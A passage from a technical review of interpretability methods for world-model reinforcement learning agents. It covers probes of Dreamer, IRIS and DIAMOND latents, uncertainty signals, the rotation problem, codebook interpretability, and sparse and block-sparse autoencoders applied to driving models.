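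Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action, with no separate world model. In one task, the agent learns at the start of a T-shaped maze whether the treasure is up or down at the far end of a long corridor, and has to remember this until it gets there. With a corridor of length 50, the maze has 102 possible states, so the hidden state could carry at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits of information about the belief. Networks with optimal policies reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

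A network can score high on these totals but lack a particular feature. The 102 states combine 51 positions with two possible treasure locations. A network that encoded its position exactly but not the treasure's location would still score log₂ 51 = 5.67 bits, but it would have to guess which way to turn at the junction. The treasure's location, which explains the turn, contributes only one bit to the total, so it has to be measured separately.

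Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the task. During training, the hidden state came to carry less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. This fits the idea that value training discards irrelevant information, but it did not discard all of it. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the relevant variables, partly because the irrelevant ones contained much more information to begin with. Finding a variable in the hidden state is therefore weak evidence that the agent needs it.

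A network can also perform its task without encoding much of a belief. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained networks only to estimate value in tasks based on experiments with mice, in which an odour usually precedes a reward. The networks had no policy, since their outputs didn't affect the reward. A linear readout of 50-unit networks explained 61–67% of the variance in the true belief, compared with 38–41% before training. Networks with just two units still estimated value accurately, but their internal states were much less belief-like.

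The scores before training are surprisingly high. A random recurrent network can preserve a jumbled record of its recent inputs, and a flexible enough readout can compute the belief from it. Kuo and colleagues test the mapping in both directions to distinguish such a record from a belief. In the corridors, if a network stored every reading in order, a readout could compute the right belief, 0.8, from either "left, left, right" or "left, right, left". The reverse mapping would fail because the stored list can't be recovered from 0.8, and this would show that the network had not compressed its history into a belief.

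By this stricter test, agents trained on reward alone often acted optimally without learning a compact belief. Agents that also learned to predict upcoming observations and rewards came closer to one, and only they approached the optimal return in the hardest version of Tiger, where the tiger moves and the clues are poor. This is encouraging for world models, which train on prediction, but the belief-like code was in a narrow layer between the recurrent network and the policy. The recurrent layer stayed far from a compact belief, even with prediction training. Dreamer has no such narrow layer and passes *h* straight to the policy, so *h* probably contains leftover history mixed in with any belief.

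### Predicting the environment and predicting the agent

Even a latent state that perfectly matched the true belief might not explain the agent's behaviour. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model by what they predict. An environment model predicts future observations for any sequence of actions. An agent model predicts the agent's future actions for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that this particular agent and environment will produce together. In each model, two histories belong to the same state if they lead to the same predictions, so two histories may share a state in one model but not in another.

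One example is an environment with one hidden bit. The action "reset" sets the bit by a fair coin toss, "hold" leaves it unchanged, and a noisy reading of the bit follows each action. A simple controller resets, holds once or twice, and then resets again. A full environment model needs infinitely many states, because longer runs of holds can produce ever more distinct beliefs about the bit. Three memory modes are enough for the controller. The joint model has five states, because this controller never holds more than twice in a row.

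If the readings are right 80% of the time, then after a reset and a reading of 1, the chance that the bit is 1 is 0.8, and the controller will hold next. After a reset and two holds, with two readings of 1 and one of 0, the chance is again 0.8, but the controller will reset next. The correct belief about the environment is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict the controller's next action. The prediction also requires knowing how far the controller has got in its routine, which is a fact about the agent.

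In Dreamer, the policy has no memory of its own, so *h* and *z* together determine the probability of each action. But the environment features extracted from *h* and *z* might not determine it if the policy also relies on something like its place in a routine. The recurrent state could hold this information, since past actions feed into it, but a search limited to facts about the environment would miss it. In DIAMOND, the policy's recurrent memory is outside the world model, so even a complete account of the world model might not explain the action.

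The agent's habits can also narrow what its world model learns. If a model were trained only on this controller's behaviour, its data would never include three holds in a row, and it could predict everything in that data with a handful of states. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned this way may describe how the agent and environment routinely behave together, not how the environment would respond to other actions. The explanation "it could have been almost certain after ten holds" would be true of the environment, but the model would have had no data from which to learn it.

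## Can chosen features be read from a trained world model?

A researcher who has a feature in mind, such as the position of a ball, can look for it with a probe. This requires the feature's true value at every time step, so most such studies use games and simulators, where the program stores that value.

### The probing procedure

The researcher trains the agent, freezes its networks and runs it, recording an activation vector $u_i$ at each time step along with the feature's true value $y_i$. Ridge regression then finds the weights *w* and offset *b* that minimise

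$$\sum_i \left(y_i - w^\top u_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidental patterns in its training examples. The researcher then scores the probe on examples held out of training:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

An R² of 0.85 leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is still about 39% of the feature's standard deviation.

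Ridge regression can only find a feature that varies along a straight line in the space of activations, so researchers usually train a small neural network as a second probe. According to *LeWorldModel* (2026), which presents a world model trained to predict the encoded features of the next image, a linear probe tests whether information is linearly accessible, while a nonlinear probe tests whether it is present but possibly entangled with other things. The two probes can give very different results. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) passed the exact state of a simulated cart and pole through a nonlinear but reversible transformation, which preserved all the original information. A nonlinear probe recovered the state perfectly, but a linear probe did poorly.

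Three controls help interpret a probe's score. A probe trained on raw pixels shows how easy the feature is to extract without the network. A probe on an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture alone. A probe trained on shuffled labels, with each true value assigned to a random frame, shows what score to expect by chance.

A probe can also do well by memorising if neighbouring frames, which are almost identical, are split between the training and test sets. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, at first split their data by frame and got an R² of about 0.86 for a velocity, which they traced entirely to this leakage. They fixed it by putting all the frames from an episode in the same set. Testing the probe with shuffled labels would not have exposed the leakage, because shuffling also destroys the similarity between neighbouring labels.

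### Ball and paddle positions in Atari games

Zhang applied linear and nonlinear probes to every layer of IRIS and the main stages of DIAMOND. The R² values below are for the best layer of each model on Breakout. They come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the probe is trained on four-fifths of the frames and tested on the rest, until every frame has been tested.

| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
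|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |

Both trained models clearly encode the ball's horizontal position. They encode its vertical position much less accurately, with a typical error of about 65% of the standard deviation. In Pong, where the picture is simpler, the linear scores for the ball reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

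The ball is visible in the frame, so the contrast between 0.85 and −1.31 shows only that the world model makes the ball's position easier to extract. In principle, even a linear probe on the pixels could locate the ball against the black background by weighting each bright pixel by its column. The pixel probe probably failed because it had too many weights for its data, with 12,288 numbers in each 64 by 64 colour image and only 8,000 training frames. The shuffled-label scores suggest the same problem, since a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0, and −0.5 means that it has fitted noise. A stronger penalty on large weights would have raised the negative scores to around zero, and a small image-recognition network would surely have found the ball. For the paddle, the world model doesn't improve even on the linear pixel probe.

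Predicting the environment also contributed little to the IRIS result. The component that turns a single image into tokens already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that models the dynamics raised this by only 0.02. In DIAMOND, the linear score was as low as −1.45 in the early layers, peaked at 0.81 in the narrowest part of the network, and fell to −0.27 in a later layer. A nonlinear probe scored 0.91 on that later layer, so a researcher using only a linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the layer had lost the ball's position.

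Zhang did not probe the ball's direction of travel, which would have been closer to what Acharya and colleagues had in mind, because a good Breakout player needs to know whether the ball is rising or falling and a single frame doesn't show this. Zhang acknowledges that single-frame probes may miss such structure.

### Velocity, which a single image does not show

A still image without motion blur shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. If *q* is the arrangement of the scene, *g* renders it and *E* encodes the image, then the code is *E*(*g*(*q*)). Two scenes with the same arrangement but opposite velocities therefore get the same code, however good the encoder is, and no probe of that code can tell them apart.

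Zhang and colleagues confirm this in *Frozen in a Frame*, using the released LeWorldModel networks on four benchmarks. Linear probes on single-frame codes recovered positions with an R² of about 0.95 but did no better than chance on velocities. Giving the probes the codes of three successive frames did not help, although they could in principle have subtracted one position from the next. A likely reason is that an object moves only slightly between frames, so even small errors in the two positions are large compared with the distance moved.

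A model that combines several frames can do better. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks, and used nonlinear probes with whole episodes held out. They expressed each probe's error as a percentage of the error from shuffled targets, so 100% means that the probe found nothing. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright, the velocity errors were:

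| Model and input | Velocity error |
|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, one image | 131% |
| TD-MPC2, three images | 11% |
| LeWorldModel, one image | 130% |
| LeWorldModel, three images | 10% |
| DreamerV3, images with recurrent memory | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3, exact positions and velocities | 2.3% |

The one-image rows are the control that Zhang's Atari study lacked. They show that the current image doesn't contain the feature, so DreamerV3's 9.5% must come from its memory. This is good evidence that a Dreamer-type latent state can hold a physical quantity that no single image contains. Across all three tasks, errors were usually 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. They followed the same pattern when each agent's own controller chose the actions, so the result doesn't depend on random actions.

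An outside observer could still easily estimate velocity from two or three recent frames. Velocity is one of the summaries of history that a hand-built feature can usually replace. A feature that depends on the model's own past errors would be harder to replace.

### Accumulated surprise in Dreamer's memory

Aadithiyan looked for such a feature in a small version of DreamerV3, with a 256-dimensional recurrent state *h*, trained on CartPole and two similar tasks. The KL divergence between Dreamer's prior and posterior measures how surprising an observation was. Aadithiyan calls the model confused when this divergence has been high for several steps in a row, and asks whether *h* encodes this confusion even though no loss directly trains it to.

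The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the entries of *h* into a probability. It is trained to predict whether the surprise at the current step is above the median. Because *h* contains nothing from the current observation, the probe has to forecast that surprise from the past. Surprises tend to come in streaks, so recent surprise is a natural predictor.

The main test tries to separate accumulated surprise from current surprise. Aadithiyan pooled 10,000 ordinary states with noisy copies of them and sorted them into ten bands of similar current surprise. Within each band, the 30% of states with the lowest reconstruction error formed one group and the 30% with the highest formed another. The two groups had nearly the same average surprise (22.9 and 23.9 nats), but reconstruction error was about nine times as high in the second. The probe is scored by AUROC, the probability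 that it gives a random member of the second group a higher score than a random member of the first. Random guessing would score 0.5.

On CartPole, the probe averaged 0.72 over five training runs. Disagreement among five separately trained world models, a standard measure of uncertainty, scored 0.55, which is slightly above chance, although the abstract describes it as below. When the task was to detect unfamiliar inputs, disagreement scored 0.97 and the probe scored 0.49, so the probe isn't just a weaker detector of novelty.

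The discounted count of surprising steps mentioned earlier describes most of the probe's output:

$$C_t = \sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i \,\mathbb 1[\mathrm{KL}_{t-i} > \text{median}]$$

With γ = 0.95, a surprise from 13 steps ago counts about half as much as one now. On CartPole, the current surprise alone explains 52% of the variation in the probe's output, while the count explains 80%, so the probe also picks up earlier surprises. The results on the other two tasks are less clear.

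| | CartPole | Reacher | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched test, average AUROC | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Variation in probe output explained by the count | 80% | 26% | 86% |
| Correlation of reconstruction error with the count, at matched surprise | +0.39 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

On Pendulum, the count describes the probe best of all, but the matched test scores below chance. The test defines its groups by reconstruction error, so it measures accumulated surprise only if the two are correlated. Aadithiyan argues that the sign of this correlation predicts whether the score is above or below chance. This fits CartPole and Pendulum but not Reacher, where the correlation is slightly negative but the score is above chance. When Aadithiyan relabelled the Pendulum groups by the count itself, the score rose only to 0.53. The matched test is therefore weak evidence for accumulated surprise, and the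 count's fit is better evidence.

On CartPole, the probe may simply be detecting how fast the pole swings. Reconstruction error correlates more strongly with the pole's angular velocity (0.50) than with the count (0.40). A fast-swinging pole is hard to predict and stays fast for several steps, so a probe that detected fast swinging would look much like one that detected accumulated surprise. The pole's velocity is also one of the five numbers that this agent observes directly. Training a probe on those five numbers, or comparing states with equal pole speed, would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Aadithiyan reports neither test. The paper also describes splitting the probe's data by state and does not mention keeping episodes whole, so neighbouring steps from one streak could have ended up on both sides of the split.

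### Why the probe's direction may look hidden

Aadithiyan also reports that the probe's direction lies 88 degrees from the space spanned by the 50 principal components of *h*, the directions in which *h* varies most. A random direction in 256 dimensions would lie only about 64 degrees from such a space. Aadithiyan concludes that any method that relies on directions of high variance would miss the signal, which would matter a great deal to anyone searching for features without naming them first.

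However, the weights of a probe don't necessarily point along the direction in which the feature varies. In linear discriminant analysis, a close relative of logistic regression, the weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two groups and Σ is the covariance within them. Dividing by the covariance favours directions with little variance, because there is less noise there. Suppose two groups differ by one unit in each of two independent coordinates, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 1. The difference between the groups lies at 45 degrees to both axes, but the weights are in the ratio 1 to 100, so *w* lies more than 89 degrees from the high-variance axis. The feature is present in both coordinates, and the probe mostly uses the cleaner one.

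The 88 degrees could arise in the same way. Aadithiyan ruled out two other explanations, a saturated gate in the recurrent network and a signal confined to one block of units, but neither check tests this explanation. Training a second probe on the 50 principal components alone would show whether the signal is really missing from them.

### What the edits show

Zhang and Aadithiyan each edited activations along their probe's direction and concluded that the network uses the feature, but neither set of edits shows that the feature affects what the agent does.

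Zhang pushed activations in the middle of the IRIS transformer by increasing amounts α and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions of the next tokens. The size of the push and the size of the change had a correlation of 0.97 for both ball coordinates and for the paddle. For small edits, though, the divergence in any direction grows roughly as

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, \hat w^\top F\, \hat w,$$

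where *F* describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. If the edit sizes are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or 0.97. So an arbitrary direction would give about the same figure, provided that the model's predictions are at all sensitive to it. Zhang reports no edits in random directions, which would have been the way to check.

At the largest push reported, the paddle edit changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball edits (0.033 against 0.002). Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle's position than on the ball's. The activations may also normally vary less along the paddle direction, which would make the same push a more extreme change. Neither number measures whether the edited model predicted a ball or paddle in the new place. And since Micheli and colleagues gave the IRIS policy only decoded images,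 the edits could affect its actions only by changing those images.

Aadithiyan used random directions as a control, but the main outcome was the probe's own score. With *v* for the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edit removes that direction from *h*:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The probe's score depends on *h* only through *h*·*v*, which the edit sets to zero for every state, so the score must change whatever the rest of the network does. A random direction in 256 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to *v*, so removing it hardly alters the score. The reported change of −0.586, against an average of 0.001 for 50 random directions, therefore follows from the arithmetic and doesn't show that the model uses the signal. A second version, which replaced the value along *v* with one from another real state that had the opposite level of confusion, has the same problem.

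Aadithiyan also tested a "routing decision" between checking a real observation and continuing with imagination. The edit flipped this decision in 82% of cases, compared with 25% for random directions. But the decision rule, which Aadithiyan had added for this purpose, was a threshold on the probe's score, so the flips again result from changing the score.

One step after the edit, 81% of the change in the score remained, and after ten steps 50% remained. This persistence was not automatic, because the recurrent network could have erased the change or rebuilt the missing value. It shows that the memory carries the edited component forward. But recurrent networks of this kind preserve part of their state by design, and the test with random edits measured their effect on the confusion score, not how long they lasted. A fair comparison would edit a random direction and track how much of the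 change along that direction remains.

The edit had no clear effect on the outcomes that did not depend on the probe. It did not change next-step prediction error more than random edits did in any of five training runs. In the single model checked, its effect on how far imagined rollouts drifted from the real trajectory was also similar to that of random edits. Aadithiyan accepts that the signal does not determine how good the predictions are. The experiments could not have shown an effect on the agent's choices, because a uniformly random policy picked all the actions in the data.

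A practical comparison also casts some doubt on the signal's usefulness. Aadithiyan measured how many of the most surprising steps each rule would catch if real observations were limited to 30% of steps. The probe did no better than a simple threshold on the previous step's surprise on CartPole, and slightly worse on Pendulum. On Reacher it caught 54% of those steps, against 27% for the threshold. But the discounted count explains only 26% of the probe's output on Reacher, so there is no good description of what the probe detects on the one task where it clearly helps.

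### Training a model to signal doubt

An explanation such as "the agent slowed down because its model was unreliable here" would help an operator if the signal behind it could be trusted. Disagreement between models is a poor measure of reliability during long imagined rollouts. *Biased Dreams* tested Dreamer-type models on four control tasks, using five small networks that each predicted the next latent state. When rollouts began in unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The rollouts had drifted back to latent states that were common in training, where the five networks agreed even though the prediction no longer matched the environment. On CartPole, Aadithiyan's confusion score did rise with this sort of drift, with a correlation of about 0.39.

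Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, took a different approach and trained the model to produce a measure of doubt. DreamerV3's prior mixes a fixed 1% of uniform probability into every forecast, however familiar the situation. Wen and colleagues replaced that constant with a quantity *u* that depends on the situation and the proposed action:

$$u = \frac{W}{W + S}, \qquad p = (1-u)\,\hat p + \frac{u}{K}$$

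Here *S* is the total evidence for the forecast, computed from the forecasting network's outputs, *W* is a constant set to 2, $\hat p$ is the forecast that the evidence supports, and *K* is the number of possible values for each part of the code. The doubt is 0.01, as in DreamerV3, when *S* is 198, and rises to 0.5 when *S* is 2. An extra loss term pushes the evidence towards zero, and the ordinary prediction loss keeps it high only for combinations of situation and action that the agent has encountered.

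Wen and colleagues tested this in a first-person maze by opening a door that had stayed sealed throughout training, revealing a new room with familiar wall textures. On a DreamerV3 base, the trained doubt distinguished the new room from familiar places with an AUROC of 0.77. In the unmodified model, the KL surprise scored 0.24, the spread of the forecast scored 0.31, and disagreement among separately trained models scored 0.21. These scores are all well below 0.5, so by these measures the new room looked more familiar than the rest of the maze. They did not test a probe for accumulated surprise, but a running count of surprises would probably fail too, because each step in the new room produced so little surprise.

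The doubt can also affect actions. Wen and colleagues added a rule that turns the agent around if the doubt stays above an alarm level for three frames. In a demonstration with a repainted dead end, the agent reached the goal in 190 steps with the rule and 362 without it, using the same trained networks and random seed. This was only one pair of runs, but across the two altered maps, 143 of the 145 turns triggered by the rule happened inside a changed room.

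"It turned around because its doubt stayed above the alarm level" is a faithful explanation of those turns, since the rule is part of the agent's code. Aadithiyan's signal has no such connection to an action. But the built-in version is only a partial answer to Acharya and colleagues' conjecture, because the researchers added the feature themselves instead of extracting one the agent had learned on its own. It also gives an operator little detail, since it doesn't identify what was unfamiliar.

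### What a probe can establish

Passing the first of the four tests for an explanatory feature mostly depends on choosing a good target. People readily understand a ball's position or a pole's speed, but a discounted count of above-median KL divergences needs translating, perhaps into "its recent forecasts have been going wrong". Because the target is chosen in advance, a probe can find only what somebody thought to look for, such as the 132 features that Acharya and colleagues computed from the grid.

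Probes are best suited to the second test, whether the latent state encodes the feature. A high score on held-out episodes, well above the controls, is good evidence that it does. A low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a different probe might succeed, or the same probe might succeed on a different part of the network. For example, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports that the chosen task variable in DreamerV3 could be read from the numbers that define the posterior distribution, but not from the sampled code or the recurrent state.

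A probe cannot show whether the policy's actions depend on the feature, which is the third test. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to its predictions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell. Testing dependence requires editing the latent state. In DreamerV3, the edit must change the recurrent state to have an effect beyond one step, since *RolloutFaith* (2026) reports that the later effect disappears when the experimenter restores that state.

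The fourth test is whether the feature adds something to an explanation made from observations, and the right comparison depends on the claim. To show that a feature is missing from the current image, a researcher should give the image to a probe strong enough to find the feature if it were there. The one-image models in the CartPole study come close to this, but a linear probe on raw pixels does not. To show that a feature adds something to the agent's history, the researcher must also give the comparison probe the recent observations and actions.

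Mistaken beliefs are the hardest features to read from a world model, although they are also the hardest for an outside observer to identify without it. A researcher trains the probe on true values, so when its output differs from the truth, either the model or the probe could be wrong. With an R² of 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position, sizeable probe errors are routine. Suppose the probe places the ball left of its true position on the screen, and the agent then misses. To attribute the miss to a mistaken belief, the researcher would also need to show that the agent moved to where the probe placed the ball, and that such matches occur more often than probe errors alone would produce.

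## Can features be found without naming them first?

To discover a feature that nobody thought to probe for, a researcher has to divide the latent state into parts without using labels and then work out what each part means. This is difficult because a latent state can contain all the right information and still have no obvious parts.

### The rotation problem

Suppose a model of a moving ball has two latent entries, position *p* and speed *s* (positive to the right, negative to the left), each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Another model of the same ball might instead hold

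$$m = \frac{p+s}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad n = \frac{p-s}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Adding and subtracting *m* and *n* gives back *p* and *s* (up to a constant factor), so this model has the same information and can predict equally well. But *m* means little by itself. It equals 1.41 both for a ball at position 1 moving at speed 1 and for a motionless ball at position 2. A linear probe trained with speed labels would learn to subtract *n* from *m*. A researcher without labels wouldn't know to do this, and could turn the axes by any other angle to get another pair of numbers.

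Sometimes the spread of the values shows which axes to use. If *p* and *s* were independent and uniformly distributed, a scatter plot of many moments would fill a square, and its sides would give the axes away. But if they are independent Gaussians, the plot is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle:

$$e^{-(p^2+s^2)/2} = e^{-(m^2+n^2)/2}.$$

In that case *m* and *n* are independent Gaussians too, and no statistic of the distribution can tell the two pairs apart.

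Some world models are designed to have Gaussian latents. LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar codes to observations that are close in time, while pushing the codes as a whole towards a standard Gaussian. LeWorldModel uses the same Gaussian constraint. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA's training loss is lowest exactly when the learned code is *Qz*, where *z* is the vector of the world's true latent variables and *Q* is a rotation or reflection. The proof assumes that the true variables are Gaussian and that each drifts separately at the same rate, keeping a correlation of ρ from one moment to the next. Any nonlinear distortion raises the loss because a linear function of a true variable keeps the full correlation ρ over time, while a quadratic one keeps only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.95, these correlations are 0.95,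 0.90 and 0.86.

A linear probe can therefore recover every true variable if labels are available, but without labels the variables can't be identified, because *Q* could be any rotation. The agent's performance doesn't determine *Q* either. Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the rotated latent space gives the same plan at the same cost, provided that rotation doesn't change the cost function.

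Choosing between the pairs therefore takes some further assumption about the world. Several would work for the ball:

- Actions have few direct effects. Braking lowers *s* by 1 and leaves *p* alone for the moment, but it lowers *m* by 0.71 and raises *n* by 0.71. A researcher who assumes that each action directly changes only a few variables would choose *p* and *s*.
- Variables change at different rates. If *p* and *s* drift separately but *p* is more persistent, the next value of *m* has a covariance of (ρ_p − ρ_s)/2 with the current value of *n*, which shows that the two are mixtures. (In a real ball, speed also feeds into position, so the drift is not separate.)
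- Each variable affects only part of the observation. A mixture of two variables affects everything that either of them affects, so the unmixed pair has the sparser pattern of effects.
- Variables affect the observation through independent mechanisms. One formal version assumes that changes in different variables move the observation in perpendicular directions. If a unit change in *p* moves it by *a* and a unit change in *s* by *b*, the effects of *m* and *n* have an inner product of (a² − b²)/2, so the mixing shows unless *a* and *b* are equal. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, suggest this as an alternative to their own method and leave open when it would be enough.

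If the chosen assumption is false, the method will still produce a set of axes, and they will be wrong.

The theorem does not cover Dreamer. Its stochastic latent is categorical, and its recurrent network gates each entry of its memory separately, so rotating that memory would change how the network works. Even so, Dreamer's latent state varies a great deal between training runs. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained several world models repeatedly and measured how well the best linear map, plus a constant, could translate one run's latents into another's. The average R² was over 95% for their own model, 87.5% for TD-MPC2 and only 43.4% for DreamerV3, so two DreamerV3 runs differ by much more than a rotation. Each run collected its own training data, which may explain some of the difference, but TD-MPC2's runs did too. A list of features for one Dreamer agent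 would probably not apply to a retrained copy.

### Discrete codes

Discrete codes seem to avoid the rotation problem, since each code is either present or absent. IRIS uses such codes as its image tokens, drawing them from a codebook, which is a fixed list of learned vectors. If one code meant "water" and another "stone", anyone could tell from the tokens what the model had encoded.

Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, tested whether each code has one meaning in Crafter. They trained an IRIS agent with 512 codes until it stopped improving, then recorded 127,434 transitions over 714 episodes. For each code the model used in an image, they used Grad-CAM, a standard gradient-based method, to make a heatmap of the regions most closely tied to it. They cropped the image to those regions and embedded the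 crops with ResNet-50, an image classifier. If a code has one meaning, its crops should have similar embeddings.

Eaton and colleagues discarded about 90% of the heatmaps because they were entirely zero, which left 205,231 heatmaps from 477 codes. Most of these codes were hardly more consistent than randomly chosen crops. A few had a recognisable subject, such as grass, water, stone or the numbers in the agent's inventory, but even the best of them had exceptions.

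Eaton and colleagues give a plausible reason. The autoencoder is trained only to rebuild the whole image from all its codes together, so training doesn't reward giving each object its own code. The encoder is also deep enough for every code to depend on the entire image, even though each code nominally describes one region.

The measurements may make the codes look somewhat worse than they are. Grad-CAM discards negative influences, so a code with an empty heatmap may still have an effect. ResNet-50 was trained on photographs and may not distinguish small pieces of pixel art well. A more basic limitation, which better measurements would not remove, is that the codes describe the current image. "Grass" and "water" are already on the screen, so even a perfectly readable codebook would add little to an explanation made from observations.

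Some later researchers fit a separate dictionary to a trained network, so that several features can share one activation vector. Others train the world model itself to have sparse codes that predict the consequences of actions, and look for meaning in which group of units is active rather than in single units. Neither approach contradicts what Eaton and colleagues found about single codes in IRIS.

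### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. As Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, it usually has at least as many features as the activation vector has entries, and it learns to reconstruct the vector while keeping most features at zero. With *u* for the activation vector and *f* for the features, a common form is

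$$
f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}u + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad
\hat u = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad
\min\ \lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1 .
$$

The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the last term penalises the sum of the feature values. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot policies and of models that combine world prediction with action, uses a variant that keeps only the *k* largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. An additional loss term trains rarely used features on the remaining error.

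The penalty can solve the rotation problem for features that are usually absent. Suppose one entry of the latent state represents a traffic light and another a pedestrian, and the two rarely appear together. A scene with only a traffic light is (1, 0) on the natural axes, which gives a penalty of 1. On axes turned by 45 degrees it is (0.71, 0.71), which gives a penalty of 1.41, so training favours the natural axes.

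Position and speed are different because they are nearly always nonzero. A ball with *p* = *s* = 1 has a penalty of 2 on the natural axes and only 1.41 on the rotated ones. But if *p* and *s* are independent standard Gaussians, the average penalty is about 1.60 at every angle, so it does not favor *p* and *s* over *m* and *n*.

A sparse autoencoder may also break a continuous quantity into many pieces. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) reports this for a model of three-dimensional shapes. The autoencoder learned a set of features that each switched on in their own region, rather than one feature that grew as a point moved along an axis. By analogy, an autoencoder might represent the full range of a ball's speed with twenty features, each for a narrow band. People could understand these features, but an explanation would have to combine them to describe the ball's speed as a single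 quantity.

### Block-sparse features in driving models

Block-sparse methods address this fragmentation by making each dictionary unit a block, or small group of directions. A block is either on or off, but its values can vary continuously while it is on. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares blocks with ordinary sparse autoencoders on three driving models, DriveLaW, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which combine scene prediction with action generation. The researchers froze the models and recorded activations from three layers of each while it chose actions. The larger of their two datasets had 68,538 scenes for training the dictionaries and 6,653 for validation.

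The ordinary dictionaries had 4,096 single directions, and the block dictionaries had 1,024 blocks of four directions. Each could use 64 units for every image patch. Tao and colleagues also developed a spatial version, in which a block can contribute to neighbouring patches. This is useful for roads, which extend across many patches. In this version, a second pass also corrects errors left by the first.

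To see what the units corresponded to, they labelled 300 camera images with the positions of cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights, mostly by automatic methods. For each kind of object, they picked the unit whose activity best matched its location and scored the match on separate images. An F1 score of 1 means that the unit was active exactly where the object was. The results for the larger dataset, averaged over the nine layers, were:

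| Dictionary | Reconstruction of activations (R²) | Location of objects by a single unit (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.680 | 0.238 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder (nested dictionaries) | 0.668 | 0.337 |
| Ordinary blocks | 0.751 | 0.329 |
| Spatial blocks | 0.755 | 0.348 |

Blocks reconstruct more than single features, partly because 64 blocks of four directions have 256 adjustable numbers per patch, while 64 single features have only 64. The object scores are modest. With spatial blocks, roads scored 0.675, but cars, large vehicles and traffic lights averaged about 0.24. Some units correspond to recognisable things, such as the rear ends of cars, but most objects have no single unit that marks where they are.

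The rotation problem also recurs within each block. In the ordinary block method, rotating the four directions within a block changes neither the reconstruction nor the size of the block's contribution, so the individual directions need not mean anything. Tao and colleagues find a meaningful direction inside a block by fitting it to labels, as a probe does.

They then edited a different block of SimWAM in each of two scenes where the model's planned route led to an at-fault collision. In one scene, they added a direction within the block that responded to the rears of cars, and the vehicle approached more slowly and avoided a box truck. In the other, they removed a block associated with roads, whose activity tended to be higher when the lane ahead was clearer, and the vehicle slowed, changed course and avoided a delivery truck. Both edits worked with all three random seeds tried.

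Unlike the edits to IRIS and to Dreamer's confusion signal, these edits were traced to a driving plan, so they are better evidence that internal activations matter for behaviour. They are weak evidence that the *meaning* of the blocks matters. The changes were 10.3 times as large as the original activations in the first case and 2.5 times as large in the second. Tao and colleagues found the edits by searching on these same scenes, and each test covered a single four-second plan without replanning. Slowing down prevents many collisions, and a large disturbance of another kind might also have slowed the vehicle. Tao and colleagues leave to future work whether the effects are specific to these blocks and carry over to new scenes.

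### Doubts about the scores

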